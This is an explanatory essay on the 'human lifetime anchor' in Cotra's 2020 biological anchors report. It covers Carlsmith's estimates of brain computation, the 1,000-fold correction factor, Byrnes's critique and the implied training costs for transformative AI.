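# The human lifetime anchor: childhood learning as an estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI

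## What is the human lifetime anchor?

The human lifetime anchor is an estimate of how much computation it would take to train an AI system capable of transforming the world economy. It is based on the computation a human brain performs between birth and about age thirty, which is something like 10^24 operations. By that age a person can do science or run a company, so a computer that learned about as well as a brain might need about as many operations. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) developed this idea as one of six hypotheses about the computation needed to train such a system. It gives the lowest estimate of the six, and Cotra assigned it the lowest probability, about 5%.

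Ajeya Cotra wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how soon advanced AI might arrive. She released it as a draft and warned in the accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the report's numbers were "very much in flux".

Transformative AI (TAI) means AI whose effect on the world would be at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Open Philanthropy has used the term since 2016 to describe the focus of its AI grants. Cotra quantified the effect as growth in the world economy rising from about 3% a year to about 30%, so that the economy would double about every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. In the podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), Cotra explained that defining TAI only by its effects lets people discuss the change that matters without first settling whether the software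 is one program or many, or whether it has feelings.

To make the forecast more concrete, Cotra based her estimates on a single trained model that would bring about the change if many copies of it worked across the economy. An example is a virtual worker that can do anything a person can do remotely, about as well and as cheaply. She thought such a worker would be enough for TAI, and possibly a bit more than enough.

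A model gets its abilities through training. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, gives the example of a network that learns to tell dogs from cats. It starts in a random state, guesses at a labelled photograph, slightly adjusts the numbers in its internal wiring, called parameters, and repeats this for perhaps a million photographs. Each guess and adjustment takes arithmetic, which researchers count in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

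FLOP/s, the number of FLOP per second, is a measure of speed. The lifetime anchor uses total FLOP, unlike earlier forecasts based on the brain, which used FLOP/s. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 1e24 means 10^24, a one followed by 24 zeros. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so 3 OOM is a factor of 1,000.

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and people are far more sample-efficient than AI systems. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, learned from 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Cotra estimated that this equals about 100 human lifetimes of experience at the speed people read.

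### Why ask what trained the brain?

In 2020 nobody had trained a transformative model, so nobody could measure how much compute the training would take. Cotra objected to forecasting from a plot of AI's capabilities over the past fifty years because, she told Filan, nobody agrees on how to measure those capabilities. She had heard people argue that AI had automated 0.1% of jobs and so had a thousand years to go. She had also heard that researchers had solved vision, hearing, motor control and language and only had to combine them, which might take a couple of years.

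Compute can be measured, and humans are the one existing example of general intelligence from which to estimate how much is needed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that published a visual guide to Cotra's report, describes the brain's part in the argument as a "proof of concept". The computation that went into producing a human mind should be some evidence of how much compute it would take to produce another by other means. The strength of that evidence is open to dispute. Cotra herself considers the conversion from brain activity to FLOP uncertain by a couple of orders of magnitude, and a project that could afford the compute might still lack the right data or training environments. She used the date at which the compute becomes affordable as a proxy for the arrival of TAI, and expected that it could be too early or too late.

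The question is also ambiguous, because nobody has trained a brain the way engineers train a network. Epoch AI asks separately how long the training lasted and how much computation the brain did at each moment. The answer depends mostly on when one considers the training to have begun.

### The six anchors

The lifetime anchor is the hypothesis, set out in Part 3 of Cotra's report, that training transformative AI will take about as much computation as a human brain performs from birth to adulthood. The report argues that we should expect our network designs and training algorithms to be about as efficient as human learning. Multiplying a rough estimate of the brain's speed by 32 years gives about 1e24 FLOP before adjustment. The hypothesis then corrects for the inefficiency of current methods by a factor of about 1,000, which Cotra calls relatively modest.

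Somebody would have to work out the algorithm by which a baby learns and write it down, but the machine would then learn what an adult knows for itself. The hypothesis specifies the total training compute but not the size of the model. Like every estimate in the report, it assumes the algorithms of 2020, and better algorithms would reduce the compute required.

The evolution anchor starts counting from the first animals with neurons, roughly 600 million years ago. A newborn's ability to learn is the product of a very long evolutionary search, and the evolution anchor assumes that engineers would have to do a comparable amount of searching. Cotra's estimate is deliberately crude. She supposes 1e21 creatures alive at any moment, each with the nervous system of a nematode worm (about 10,000 FLOP/s), over 1e16 seconds, which gives 1e41 FLOP, 17 OOM above the lifetime figure. Epoch AI illustrates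 the gap on a drawing of the tree of life. The evolution anchor covers every branch with neurons, while the lifetime anchor covers 32 years in the life of one of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, which is too small to draw.

The three neural network anchors set the brain's history aside and ask what it would cost to train a model of about the brain's size by today's methods. Cotra assumes a model that performs about 1e16 FLOP for each second of experience, ten times her central estimate for the brain. Then

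training compute = (FLOP per second of experience) × (seconds per data point) × (number of data points)

where the number of data points grows with the number of parameters, at a rate she estimated from machine learning theory and from existing models. The middle term is the horizon length, meaning how much experience a model needs before it gets one useful signal about how well it did. A language model finds out after every word whether it guessed right. A model that plays the strategy game StarCraft may play for ten minutes before it finds out whether it won, and an animal lives for years before it has or hasn't reproduced. Cotra did not know which of these TAI would resemble, and called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. So she split the range into short, medium and long horizons, centred on about half a minute, nine hours and one year.

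The genome anchor uses the same formula with a horizon of years but far fewer parameters, about 750 million, or one for each byte of information in the human genome. The rationale is that evolution searched over compact genomes, which then produced large brains, and engineers might be able to do something similar.

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e27 (1e28 after an update against cheap training) | 5% |
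| Neural network, short horizon | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | no estimate | 10% |

Each median is the middle of a wide distribution, and Cotra told Filan that the combined estimate covers about 22 OOM. The weights are her probabilities that the least compute sufficient for TAI falls roughly where a given hypothesis puts it. (Readers who go to Epoch AI's guide will find 15, 30 and 20% for the three neural network anchors; the figures here are those in Cotra's report.)

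She acknowledged that the weights rest on judgement, and described assigning them as "the most subjective and fraught part of the exercise". Most of the criticism she received was also about the weights. Few people wanted to move an anchor by an order of magnitude or two. Some thought the lifetime anchor's amount of compute would be enough, and others thought it would take at least as much as the evolution anchor.

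### Where the idea came from

Seventy years before Cotra's report, Turing (1950) suggested that a machine might learn as a child does, with about as much effort. He guessed that a machine could hold up its end of a conversation with no more than about 10^9 binary digits of storage. But he wrote only about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would need fifty years to fill it. So he proposed programming a child's mind instead and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain contained "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and he assumed, as a first approximation, that the education would take about as much work as a human child's. This is close to the lifetime anchor, though Turing didn't estimate the compute required. He also anticipated the idea behind the evolution anchor. He wrote that nobody would find a good child machine at the first attempt,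 and he compared the series of attempts to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected the experimenter to be quicker, since a person who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that will fix it.

Later forecasters estimated the computing speed needed to run a brain, but not the total compute needed to train one. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, whose function robot vision programs could already imitate. The retina makes a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second, and each would take a computer 100 instructions, for a total of a billion instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so matching it should take about 10^14 instructions per second. Moravec, a roboticist, expected cheap machines of that power in the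 2020s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls his lower earlier estimates of 10^12 operations per second in 1974 and 10^13 in the 1980s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a higher figure of 10^16 calculations per second, available for $1,000 around 2023, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*.

Both men took learning into account. Moravec pictured large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, working through the training data once so that every robot could have a copy of the result. He did not estimate how long they would have to run. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reproduces a passage in which Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and considered software more critical. Still, Cotra told Filan that forecasts in this tradition tended to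 put human-level AI somewhere between 2010 and 2030, and that they were too early because forecasters underestimated how much computation it would take to find the right program, even with a computer able to run it. The lifetime anchor makes a minimal allowance for this search by multiplying the brain's speed by the time a person takes to grow up. At Cotra's central estimate of the brain's speed, a computer that only matched it would need about 32 years to perform 1e24 FLOP.

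## How much computation does a brain do while growing up?

The lifetime figure comes from a single multiplication. Cotra supposes that an intelligent person takes about a billion seconds, or 31.7 years, to get from infancy to peak productivity. If the brain performs about 1e15 FLOP/s all that time, then

lifetime figure = 1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

The length of childhood is uncertain by a factor of two or three at most, but reasonable estimates of the brain's speed differ by a factor of 10,000 or more. Brain cells exchange electrical and chemical signals, so nobody can count FLOP in a brain as one can in a computer. Researchers can only estimate how fast a computer would have to be to do what a brain does.

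Cotra's figure for the speed draws on *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* by a colleague, Joseph Carlsmith (2020). Carlsmith tried to estimate a speed that would be enough for a computer with the right software to perform any cognitive task a human brain can, such as reading a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and writing a competent peer review within a week. He consulted more than 30 experts because his academic background is in philosophy. He also compared four methods of estimation.

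### Counting synapses and spikes

Carlsmith most trusts what he calls the mechanistic method, which counts the signals that brain cells send one another and estimates how much arithmetic it would take to imitate each one. The chemistry inside a cell can affect what a person does only by changing the signals the cell sends out, so a model that gets the signals right can leave out the rest.

The brain has about 100 billion neurons. A neuron fires by sending a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down a long fibre to its synapses, which are its junctions with other neurons. When a spike reaches a synapse, it can release a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. An average neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, so the whole brain has between 1e14 and 1e15.

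The next step is to estimate how often a spike arrives at each synapse. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and some older estimates of the brain's speed assumed that they usually do. Carlsmith thinks this is far too high, because spikes use a lot of energy. Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of only 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and that 13 per second would take more than the whole body uses. Recordings may also exaggerate the average, since researchers are more likely to pick up active neurons than silent ones. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives

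(1e14 to 1e15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) = 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses per second

In the simplest model, a computer simulates each signal across a synapse by adding the synapse's strength to a running total for the receiving neuron. That addition is one FLOP, and it needn't be very precise. Computers usually store a number in 16 or 32 bits, but Carlsmith guesses that 8 would be enough for a synapse.

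Real synapses release the chemical partly at random, and the effect of a spike builds up and fades over some milliseconds. One researcher, Sarpeshkar, allows 40 FLOP for that rise and fall alone. Carlsmith therefore uses a range of 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, which gives a total of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. This can take as much computation as simulating the synapses, even though there are at least 1,000 times fewer neurons, because a simulation may have to check every neuron every millisecond, whether or not it fires. A simplified model of a neuron by the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 1e15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents that flow through a neuron's membrane, takes 1,200 FLOP per millisecond, or about 1e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's best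 guess is that the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more detailed than necessary.

An estimate of the computation a brain does while growing up must also include learning, as experience strengthens and weakens synapses and the brain grows new ones and loses old ones. In the summary of his Open Philanthropy report, Carlsmith calls the compute needed for learning a significant source of uncertainty, but he thinks it plausibly fits within the same range, partly because some of the processes are slow. He also considers signals that don't pass through ordinary synapses, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells and the electric fields around neurons. Some of these may well matter to what a brain can do, but he doubts that they would add much to the total because they are slower, less precise, or less common than spikes.

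### How complicated is a single neuron?

All these numbers would be far too low if each neuron did something much more complicated than adding up its inputs. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues tested how large an artificial neural network has to be to imitate one neuron. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of a neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and trained networks to predict its voltage and spikes millisecond by millisecond. They needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each to do this accurately.

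Carlsmith estimates that running this network takes about 2e10 FLOP/s. Running one for every neuron in the brain would take 2e21 FLOP/s, which would raise the lifetime figure to 2e30 FLOP, two million times the usual one. Most of the difficulty in imitating the model neuron came from one type of receptor, called NMDA. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the receptor's effects, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could imitate the neuron.

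Carlsmith finds this result interesting but does not give it much weight. The researchers thought that somebody might find a smaller network that works as well, and they released their data to help people look. They also tried to predict the voltage and each individual spike very precisely, and it isn't clear that a brain depends on such precision. Finally, a system can be hard to predict without being a powerful computer. Predicting the path of a hurricane, for example, may take a supercomputer.

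Beniaguev and colleagues suggested trying to teach a living neuron to recognise handwritten digits, since an artificial network of the size they needed to model a neuron can learn to do so. Carlsmith agrees that success would be very strong evidence that simple models of neurons leave out a lot. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised him, was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

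The shape of a neuron provides another argument for lower numbers. Its inputs arrive on branches called dendrites, and inputs on the same branch can interact before they reach the body of the cell. Dario Amodei, another of Carlsmith's advisers, pointed out that the branches form a tree, which limits how many interactions there can be. Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. Adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP, and turning the sum into an output takes perhaps 10 more, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs instead arrive on ten branches, and each branch transforms its own sum before passing it on, the total rises to 1,120 FLOP, only 11% more, although the neuron can now do more interesting things. Even if every input had its own transformation, the total would rise only about elevenfold.

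Carlsmith acknowledges a gap in this argument, which assumes that the computer processes every input at every time step, while his main estimate counts computation for a synapse only when a spike arrives. If the computer has to compute the activity of every branch each millisecond, even when few spikes arrive, then 100 or 1,000 branches per neuron could multiply the compute needed by 100 or 1,000. He thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much compute it takes to work out when neurons fire.

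### Scaling up from vision

Carlsmith's functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, at least roughly, and scales up the computation they need for that job to the whole brain. Moravec's early estimate of this kind used the retina and put the brain at about 1e14 instructions per second.

The brain is 1,000 to a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up Moravec's figure for the retina by these ratios gives 1e12 to 1e15 calculations per second for the brain. But Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, when it can also anticipate where a moving object will be and adapt to different levels of light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need around 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, which would mean 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s for the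 brain. Open Philanthropy's summary treats these higher numbers as weak evidence, since the networks may use much more computation than the retina's task requires.

A second estimate uses the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, takes about 1e9 FLOP per photograph. People can recognise about ten images a second, so a network working at that speed would need about 1e10 FLOP/s. However, the visual cortex does many things besides recognising images, and people are better at image recognition in some ways than the networks of 2020 were.

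Carlsmith had to guess how much difference these things make. In his middle case, he supposes that recognising images occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1% of the whole brain, and that a network as good as a person would need 100 times the computation. The network would then need 1e12 FLOP/s, and the brain 1e15 to 1e16. With other guesses, the figure for the brain ranges from 1e13 to 3e17. He describes the guesses as "very made-up", so the agreement with the count of synapses and spikes is only mildly reassuring. Still, an answer much higher than 1e17 would require some odd assumptions about vision.

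### Limits from energy and communication

Physics offers another kind of evidence through Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Ordinary computer arithmetic constantly erases bits. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and according to Open Philanthropy's summary, even an ideal computer with that much power could perform no more than about 7e21 FLOP/s. The limit is about 1e21 FLOP/s with 8-bit arithmetic and about 1e19 FLOP/s with current multiplication circuits.

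These would be firm upper limits if the brain worked by ordinary arithmetic. But the brain might get the same results with fewer erasures, and in theory a computer can do very complicated calculations while erasing almost nothing. Several experts Carlsmith consulted were still confident that the brain's work would take far fewer FLOP/s than these limits allow, partly because the brain's hardware probably wastes a lot of energy. Carlsmith agrees that a requirement above the limits is unlikely, but he doesn't think physics rules it out.

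The communication method estimates the brain's computation from how quickly information travels around it. AI Impacts estimated that signals cross between 2e13 and 6e14 connections in the brain every second. It then measured eight supercomputers in a similar way and found that they performed 500 to 600 FLOP for every connection crossed. If the brain has the same ratio of arithmetic to communication, it performs between 1e16 and 3e17 FLOP/s.

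Christiano got a much lower answer from a rougher comparison. He thought the brain moves information about as well as a V100, a graphics processor that sold for about $10,000 in 2020, or perhaps worse. A V100 performs up to 1e14 FLOP/s, so the brain's speed might be 1e14 FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith reports both estimates but did not check them. Jacob Cannell later expressed a similar view in the discussion of his LessWrong forum post, *Brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know*. He thought that about 1,000 graphics processors could run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network, and that what we lack is knowledge of the brain's algorithms.

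### How much should we trust 1e15?

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and less than 10% likely that matching it would take more than 1e21. He found 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s plausible, and thought the arguments for going below this range were stronger than the arguments for going above it.

Published estimates often fall between 1e12 and 1e17, but most of them share a method, which is to multiply a number of synapses by a firing rate, as Carlsmith did. If that method is wrong, those estimates are all wrong. Carlsmith also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been more sympathetic than most to low numbers.

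The best check would be to simulate a small brain and see whether it works. The tiny worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers had mapped their connections by 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Better data might not be enough. In 2017 Jonas and Kording applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, which is much simpler than a brain and let them observe and change anything. They found interesting patterns but could not work out how the chip processes information. Since these methods did not explain a chip that people designed, we shouldn't be very confident about what is essential in a brain.

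### Does it matter when growing up ends?

Compared with all this, the choice of 32 years hardly matters. If we stop at 18, the total falls from 1e24 to 5.7e23 FLOP. Leaving out eight hours of sleep a night lowers it further to 3.8e23, though neurons keep firing during sleep, so it arguably should be included. Starting at conception adds nine months, or about 2%, which Cotra says in a footnote would make no material difference. The calculation also assumes the brain computes at the same speed at every age, which is probably wrong for young children. But even if a child's brain did no computation for the first five years, the 32-year total would fall by only 16%.

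Changing the duration would alter the estimate by a factor of ten only if the count covered just over three years of life or more than 300. Cotra's model fixes the duration at 1e9 seconds (about 32 years), so all the uncertainty in the lifetime figure comes from the brain's speed.

| Case | Brain's speed (FLOP/s) | Waking hours to age 18 (FLOP) | All hours to age 32 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1e13 | 4e21 | 1e22 |
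| Central | 1e15 | 4e23 | 1e24 |
| High | 1e17 | 4e25 | 1e26 |
| Extreme | 1e21 | 4e29 | 1e30 |

The low and high cases use the ends of the range that Carlsmith found plausible, and the extreme case uses a speed that he thought had a less than 10% chance of being too low. The total is 10,000 times larger in the high case than in the low case, while changing the definition of growing up changes it by less than a factor of three.

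### What does the number measure?

The 1e24 figure estimates how many operations would be enough to match what a brain does in 32 years. Carlsmith did not try to estimate how many operations a brain really performs, and he doubts that the question has a clear meaning. He compares the problem to planning a bridge when you have a pile of bricks and know of only one other bridge. If that bridge is made of bricks, you can count them to learn how many are enough, though a better design might use fewer. If it is made of steel, you can still try to work out how many bricks would do the same job, but it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "really" contains.

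The lifetime figure is an estimate of how much arithmetic would be enough to imitate a brain for 32 years, if somebody already had the program. The estimate depends on how closely one thinks the imitation has to follow the biology. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that a simulation would need 1e15 FLOP/s if it only tracked the activity of groups of neurons, 1e18 if it tracked the spikes of individual neurons, and 1e43 if it tracked the random behaviour of single molecules. Carlsmith's range is based on the assumption that most of this detail doesn't affect what a person can do.

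The minimum computation needed could be much lower than his estimates. The brain had to fit inside a skull and run on little energy, and evolution could only modify existing designs, not start over. Neurons are also noisy, and many seem to do overlapping work, so imitating each one might be wasteful. However, Christiano expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its capacity. The minimum requirement is a separate question from how much computation the brain's own methods would take.

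A computer needs more than FLOP to run a brain. It also has to store the strengths of all those synapses and fetch them quickly, or its arithmetic units will sit idle. Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough, so a machine that can perform 1e15 FLOP/s can't necessarily run a brain, even with the right program.

### What does 1e24 FLOP cost?

According to *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), computation for the largest training runs in 2020 cost about a dollar per 1e17 FLOP. At that price, 1e24 FLOP cost only about $10 million.

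We can check this against the price of chips. A thousand V100s cost about $10 million in 2020. If they could run at full speed without interruption, they would perform 1e24 FLOP in 116 days, and the owner would still have the chips afterwards. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, could do it in about 29 days.

People found these sums very low for something that might transform the world economy. The largest training runs documented by 2020 already cost a few million dollars each, and one of them, for the StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, had used about a tenth of the lifetime figure. Other kinds of research cost far more. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* puts the cost of launching a satellite at $10 million to $500 million, and of running the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, at $1 billion a year. Google's revenue at the time was about $180 billion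 a year, or roughly $10 million every half hour.

Uncertainty about the brain's speed makes the price uncertain too. At 2020 prices, the low case in the table would cost about $100,000 and the high case about $1 billion, no more than a Mars lander. The extreme case would cost $10 trillion. Cotra's 1,000-fold correction for the inefficiency of current methods would raise the central estimate from $10 million to $10 billion.

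Computation has become cheaper since then. Between 1970 and 2010, the amount of computation a dollar could buy grew about tenfold every five to ten years. If that rate continued after 2020, the price of 1e24 FLOP would have fallen to between $600,000 and $2.5 million by 2026.

A rough calculation from the cost of renting chips gives a similar result. Nvidia's H100, a processor released in 2022, has a top speed of about 1e15 FLOP/s for the arithmetic that companies use in training. Suppose it costs $2.50 an hour to rent and a training run uses 40% of its top speed. A dollar then buys about 6e17 FLOP, and 1e24 FLOP cost about $1.7 million. Even the high case, with a brain 100 times as fast, would cost less than $200 million.

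## How did the 2020 report turn that figure into a training requirement?

Cotra turned the lifetime figure into a training requirement by multiplying it by a correction factor for the inefficiency of the methods of 2020:

training requirement = (brain's speed) × (1e9 seconds) × (correction factor)

The 1e9 seconds is a single number, but the brain's speed and the correction factor are probability distributions. For the correction factor, Cotra chose a skewed log-normal distribution with a median of about 3 orders of magnitude (OOM), or a factor of 1,000, and a standard deviation of about 5 OOM. A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. The skew makes the tail longer toward higher compute requirements.

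The medians multiply to roughly 1e15 × 1e9 × 1e3 = 1e27 FLOP. If the lifetime anchor is the right one, there is an even chance that researchers could train TAI with at most 1,000 human lifetimes of computation. If that isn't enough, they might need 10,000 lifetimes or a billion.

The distribution is very wide. If it had no skew, about two thirds of the probability would lie between a hundredth of a lifetime and 100 million lifetimes, or between 1e22 and 1e32 FLOP. The bottom of that range is less compute than AlphaStar used in 2019, and the top is above the median for the short-horizon neural network anchor. Cotra based the width on her beliefs about progress in algorithms, not on neuroscience.

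The brain's speed accounts for all the uncertainty in the lifetime figure, but most of the uncertainty in the training requirement comes from the correction factor. For example, if estimates of the brain's speed have a standard deviation of 2 OOM and the correction factor has a standard deviation of 5 OOM, the combined standard deviation is about 5.4 OOM. Even if neuroscientists found out the brain's speed exactly, that would only fall to 5 OOM.

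### Why 1,000?

Cotra says she settled on a factor of 1,000 "somewhat arbitrarily". She gives four reasons why the lifetime anchor needs a larger correction than the tenfold one she applied to the brain's speed in the neural network anchors, but she doesn't calculate that factor from them.

To test the reasons, it helps to split the correction factor into two ratios:

correction factor = (model's FLOP per second of experience ÷ brain's FLOP/s) × (model's seconds of experience ÷ 1e9)

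A model can require a lot of compute to train because it does more computation than a brain for each second of experience, because it needs more experience than a person, or both. This follows from the definition of training compute, although Cotra doesn't put it this way.

The strongest reason is that AI systems were already using far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3 trained on 100 lifetimes of text. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained for 200 lifetimes, and AlphaStar trained for 10,000. None of them was close to transforming the economy, and Cotra didn't expect scaling up to TAI to greatly reduce the need for data. These systems used 2 to 4 OOM more experience than a person, so 3 OOM is a reasonable middle value.

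However, 10,000 times the experience doesn't require 10,000 times the compute. AlphaStar's training run took about 1e23 FLOP, a tenth of the lifetime figure. Spread over 10,000 lifetimes, that is about 1e10 FLOP per second of experience, a hundred-thousandth of the brain's speed. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post looking back at the forecast, also gives about 1e23 FLOP for GPT-3. That works out to 1e12 FLOP per second of reading, a thousandth of the brain's speed.

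So the correction factor for both systems was about 0.1. A factor between 100 and 10,000 would require a model that runs at the brain's speed but still needs as much experience as these much smaller models did, and training it would take between 1e26 and 1e28 FLOP. The simplest way to make sense of the factor of 1,000 is probably to imagine a model that runs at ten times the brain's speed and needs as much experience as GPT-3, which gives 10 × 100.

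A model's size also affects its training compute in two ways, because a larger model does more computation for each second of experience and usually needs more data. Cotra estimates that making a model ten times as large raises its training compute by about 2 OOM. If the data required grows with the number of parameters to the power of 0.8, which is roughly what she assumes elsewhere, compute rises by a factor of 10 × 10^0.8, or about 63.

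This describes neural networks' behavior well, but it fits awkwardly with the lifetime anchor, which assumes that our algorithms learn about as efficiently as a child. Anyone who trusts the relationship between size and data could apply it from the models of 2020 up to one the size of the brain. Cotra gets the neural network anchors this way, and even the lowest of them has a median of 1e31 FLOP. It seems odd to use the relationship for a tenfold increase and ignore it for the rest.

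Cotra also used Paul Christiano's brief comparison of human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and cameras with eyes. According to her summary, the inventions typically take 1 to 3 orders of magnitude more energy to run, and 3 to 5 orders of magnitude more to manufacture. She thought the brain's speed was more like the energy needed to run a machine, and the computation of a whole lifetime was more like the energy needed to manufacture one. On this view, the correction for the lifetime anchor should be larger than the tenfold correction for speed.

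For the brain, Christiano compared the cost of making 20 V100 processors with the energy needed to grow brain tissue. He guessed $60,000 for the processors, which would buy 1.2 million kilowatt-hours at five cents each. The fats and proteins in a brain contain only about 2 kilowatt-hours, but that leaves out the energy used while learning. A brain that runs on 20 watts uses about 5,600 kilowatt-hours in 32 years. Because the lifetime figure is an estimate of the computation over those years, the smaller gap of 1 to 3 orders of magnitude seems like the better comparison.

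Babies may also start with built-in priors that make learning faster. Cotra mentions faces, the structure of language, simple physics, and the expectation that objects have edges. Engineers might need some trial and error to give a model the same priors, or the model might need extra training at the start to catch up. But this can't justify a factor of 1,000 unless catching up takes far more computation than a lifetime of learning. One extra lifetime of computation would only double the total.

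The adjustment therefore depends mostly on the argument from experience. A reader who accepts only that argument could defend increasing the figure by anywhere from 2 to 4 orders of magnitude, which would put the median between 1e26 and 1e28 FLOP.

Cotra's correction to the evolution anchor was also a judgement call. She gave it the same standard deviation of 5 OOM, but a median of zero and a longer tail towards lower compute. She saw reasons to lower the median, since engineers could use smaller populations than nature did and test more directly for the abilities they want. She left it at zero partly to keep the report simple, and partly because she might have underestimated how much computation evolution did.

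### Does the correction count inefficiency twice?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2021 to adding a penalty based on the comparison with artifacts. He argued that Carlsmith's conversion of neurons and synapses into FLOP/s already accounts for the difference between biology and human technology, so the penalty counts the same inefficiency twice.

He illustrated this with electricity. If a computer performs 5e9 FLOP for each joule of energy, then 1e15 FLOP/s takes 200 kilowatts. A brain uses about 20 watts, so the computer is already 10,000 times less efficient. The 200 kilowatts is already the power use of a human artifact, so it would be a mistake to raise it to 200 megawatts on the grounds that human artifacts are generally 1,000 times less efficient than biological ones.

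Byrnes is right about hardware. Christiano's processor figures measure the energy and money needed per FLOP, and a forecaster accounts for both when converting FLOP into dollars at market prices. These figures give no reason to increase the number of FLOP.

But Cotra meant the correction to cover the quality of our network designs and learning algorithms. Carlsmith's estimate assumes the right software, which nobody had in 2020, and an inefficient algorithm needs more operations on any hardware. If a model needed 1,000 lifetimes of computation to learn what a person learns in one, and had to finish in 32 years, it really would use 200 megawatts on the computer in Byrnes's example. Whether the 200-megawatt figure is a mistake therefore depends on the reason for multiplying by 1,000.

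The objection also doesn't address the evidence about experience, which Byrnes answered separately. He asked what would follow if human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm very different from deep neural networks, and researchers eventually discover and understand that algorithm. A computer running it should need about as much experience as a person does, so the large amounts of data that GPT-3 and AlphaStar needed would be irrelevant. This follows from his assumptions, but he said he didn't exactly believe them, and he offered no evidence for them in that argument. Cotra was estimating what training would take with the methods of 2020.

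Byrnes went further and guessed that the correction factor should be much less than 1, once engineers had spent a few years improving the new algorithm. He argued that imitating a brain neuron by neuron is wasteful. A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but it would take far longer if it had to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator. Similarly, a ring of 30 neurons might only produce a regular rhythm, and a programmer could replace the ring with a single line of code containing a sine function.

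The example works because we know what the ring of neurons is for. Nobody knows how much of the brain could be replaced so simply, and the parts that do the learning might not be replaceable in this way. Still, a factor below 1 is possible, and Cotra's original distribution allowed for it. Byrnes thought there was more than a 25% chance that, under his assumptions, training TAI would cost less than $10 million.

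### From 1e27 to 1e28, and down again

The final forecast uses a higher median than 1e27 FLOP. Cotra removed very low values from the lifetime anchor's distribution because she thought companies would already have trained TAI if it took so little compute. This cut about 30% of the distribution, all of it below 1e27 FLOP, so the new median is the old 65th percentile. Part 4 of the report gives it as about 1e28 FLOP, or 10,000 lifetimes.

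Part 4 then allows for better algorithms. Each anchor has its own rate of improvement and its own limit:

| Anchor | Requirement halves every | Total improvement allowed | Median in 2020 (FLOP) | Median by 2100 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 2 OOM | 1e28 | 1e26 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 3 years | 2 OOM | 1e31 | 3e29 |
| Genome | 3 years | 3 OOM | 3e33 | 3e30 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 2 years | 3 OOM | 3e34 | 3e31 |
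| Neural network, long horizon | 2 years | 4 OOM | 1e38 | 1e34 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 5 OOM | 1e41 | 1e36 |

The lifetime anchor has the slowest improvement and shares the lowest limit. This makes some sense, since an anchor that assumes efficient learning leaves less room for improvement. But even at the limit of 1e26 FLOP, training in 2100 would take as much computation as 100 people do while growing up. If the requirement kept halving every 3.5 years, it would reach this limit after about 23 years, in the early 2040s.

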